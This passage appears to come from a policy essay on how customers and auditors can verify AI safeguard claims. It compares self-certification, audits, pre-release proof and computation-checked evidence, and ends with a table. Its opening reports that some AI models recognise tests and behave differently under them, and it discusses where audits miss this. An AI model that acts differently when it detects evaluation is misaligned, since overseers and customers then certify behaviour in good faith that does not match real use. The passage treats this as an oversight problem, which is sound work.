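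According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when they recognize a test. A large enough penalty might have deterred Volkswagen's engineers, who wrote their software deliberately, but a model can behave differently under test without anyone at the developer intending or knowing it. An executive could then sign an inaccurate statement about the safeguard in good faith.

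Tests can also differ from real use in ordinary ways, such as conversation length. The 3,000 requests might each begin a new conversation, while many people talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A test of only single requests wouldn't reveal this, even if the model couldn't distinguish the test from real use.

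An auditor could check how well a safeguard works in use by reviewing a random sample of real conversations. This would take a lot of work because harmful requests are rare. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, the auditor would have to review about three million to find 3,000 harmful ones. A classifier could narrow them down, but it might overlook the same requests that the safeguard missed. The conversations are also private. The auditor's software could count the misses inside a secure enclave without showing anyone the text, but somebody would still have to check that the software was counting correctly.

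### What each approach can do

Evidence checked by computation is strongest on the model's identity and weakest on its behavior in real use. An independent auditor with access to real conversations is better at judging that behavior than at confirming the model's identity. Waiting for standards would help auditors agree on how to count repeated tests and when to repeat an audit, but until then customers would have no mandatory check on any of these problems.

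| | Different model in use | System changes after the audit | Withheld or partial results | Different behavior under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed self-certification | Makes someone liable for a false version number, but can't show which version ran | Can require a new signature, but the company judges which changes matter | Works if the statement must list every run and the penalty is large enough | Fails if the signer doesn't know |
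| Independent auditors | Can compare files and query the public service | A yearly visit misses short-lived changes | Can supply secret requests and look for missing runs, but can't rule out hidden ones | Can check real conversations, if the company allows it |
| Proof before release | Can limit approval to one version | Can require new approval, at the cost of delay | Can count every official attempt | A formal proof covers tests and real use alike, but only for narrow properties |
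| Evidence checked by computation | Can show which files a particular machine runs | Detects any change to a hashed file, but not new behavior by users | Detects missing results from registered runs only | Shows that the test ran as described, not that real use resembles it |
| Waiting for standards | Leaves customers to rely on voluntary checks | Could produce agreed triggers and expiry dates | Could produce agreed rules for repeated tests | Gives researchers time, but no guarantee of a solution |
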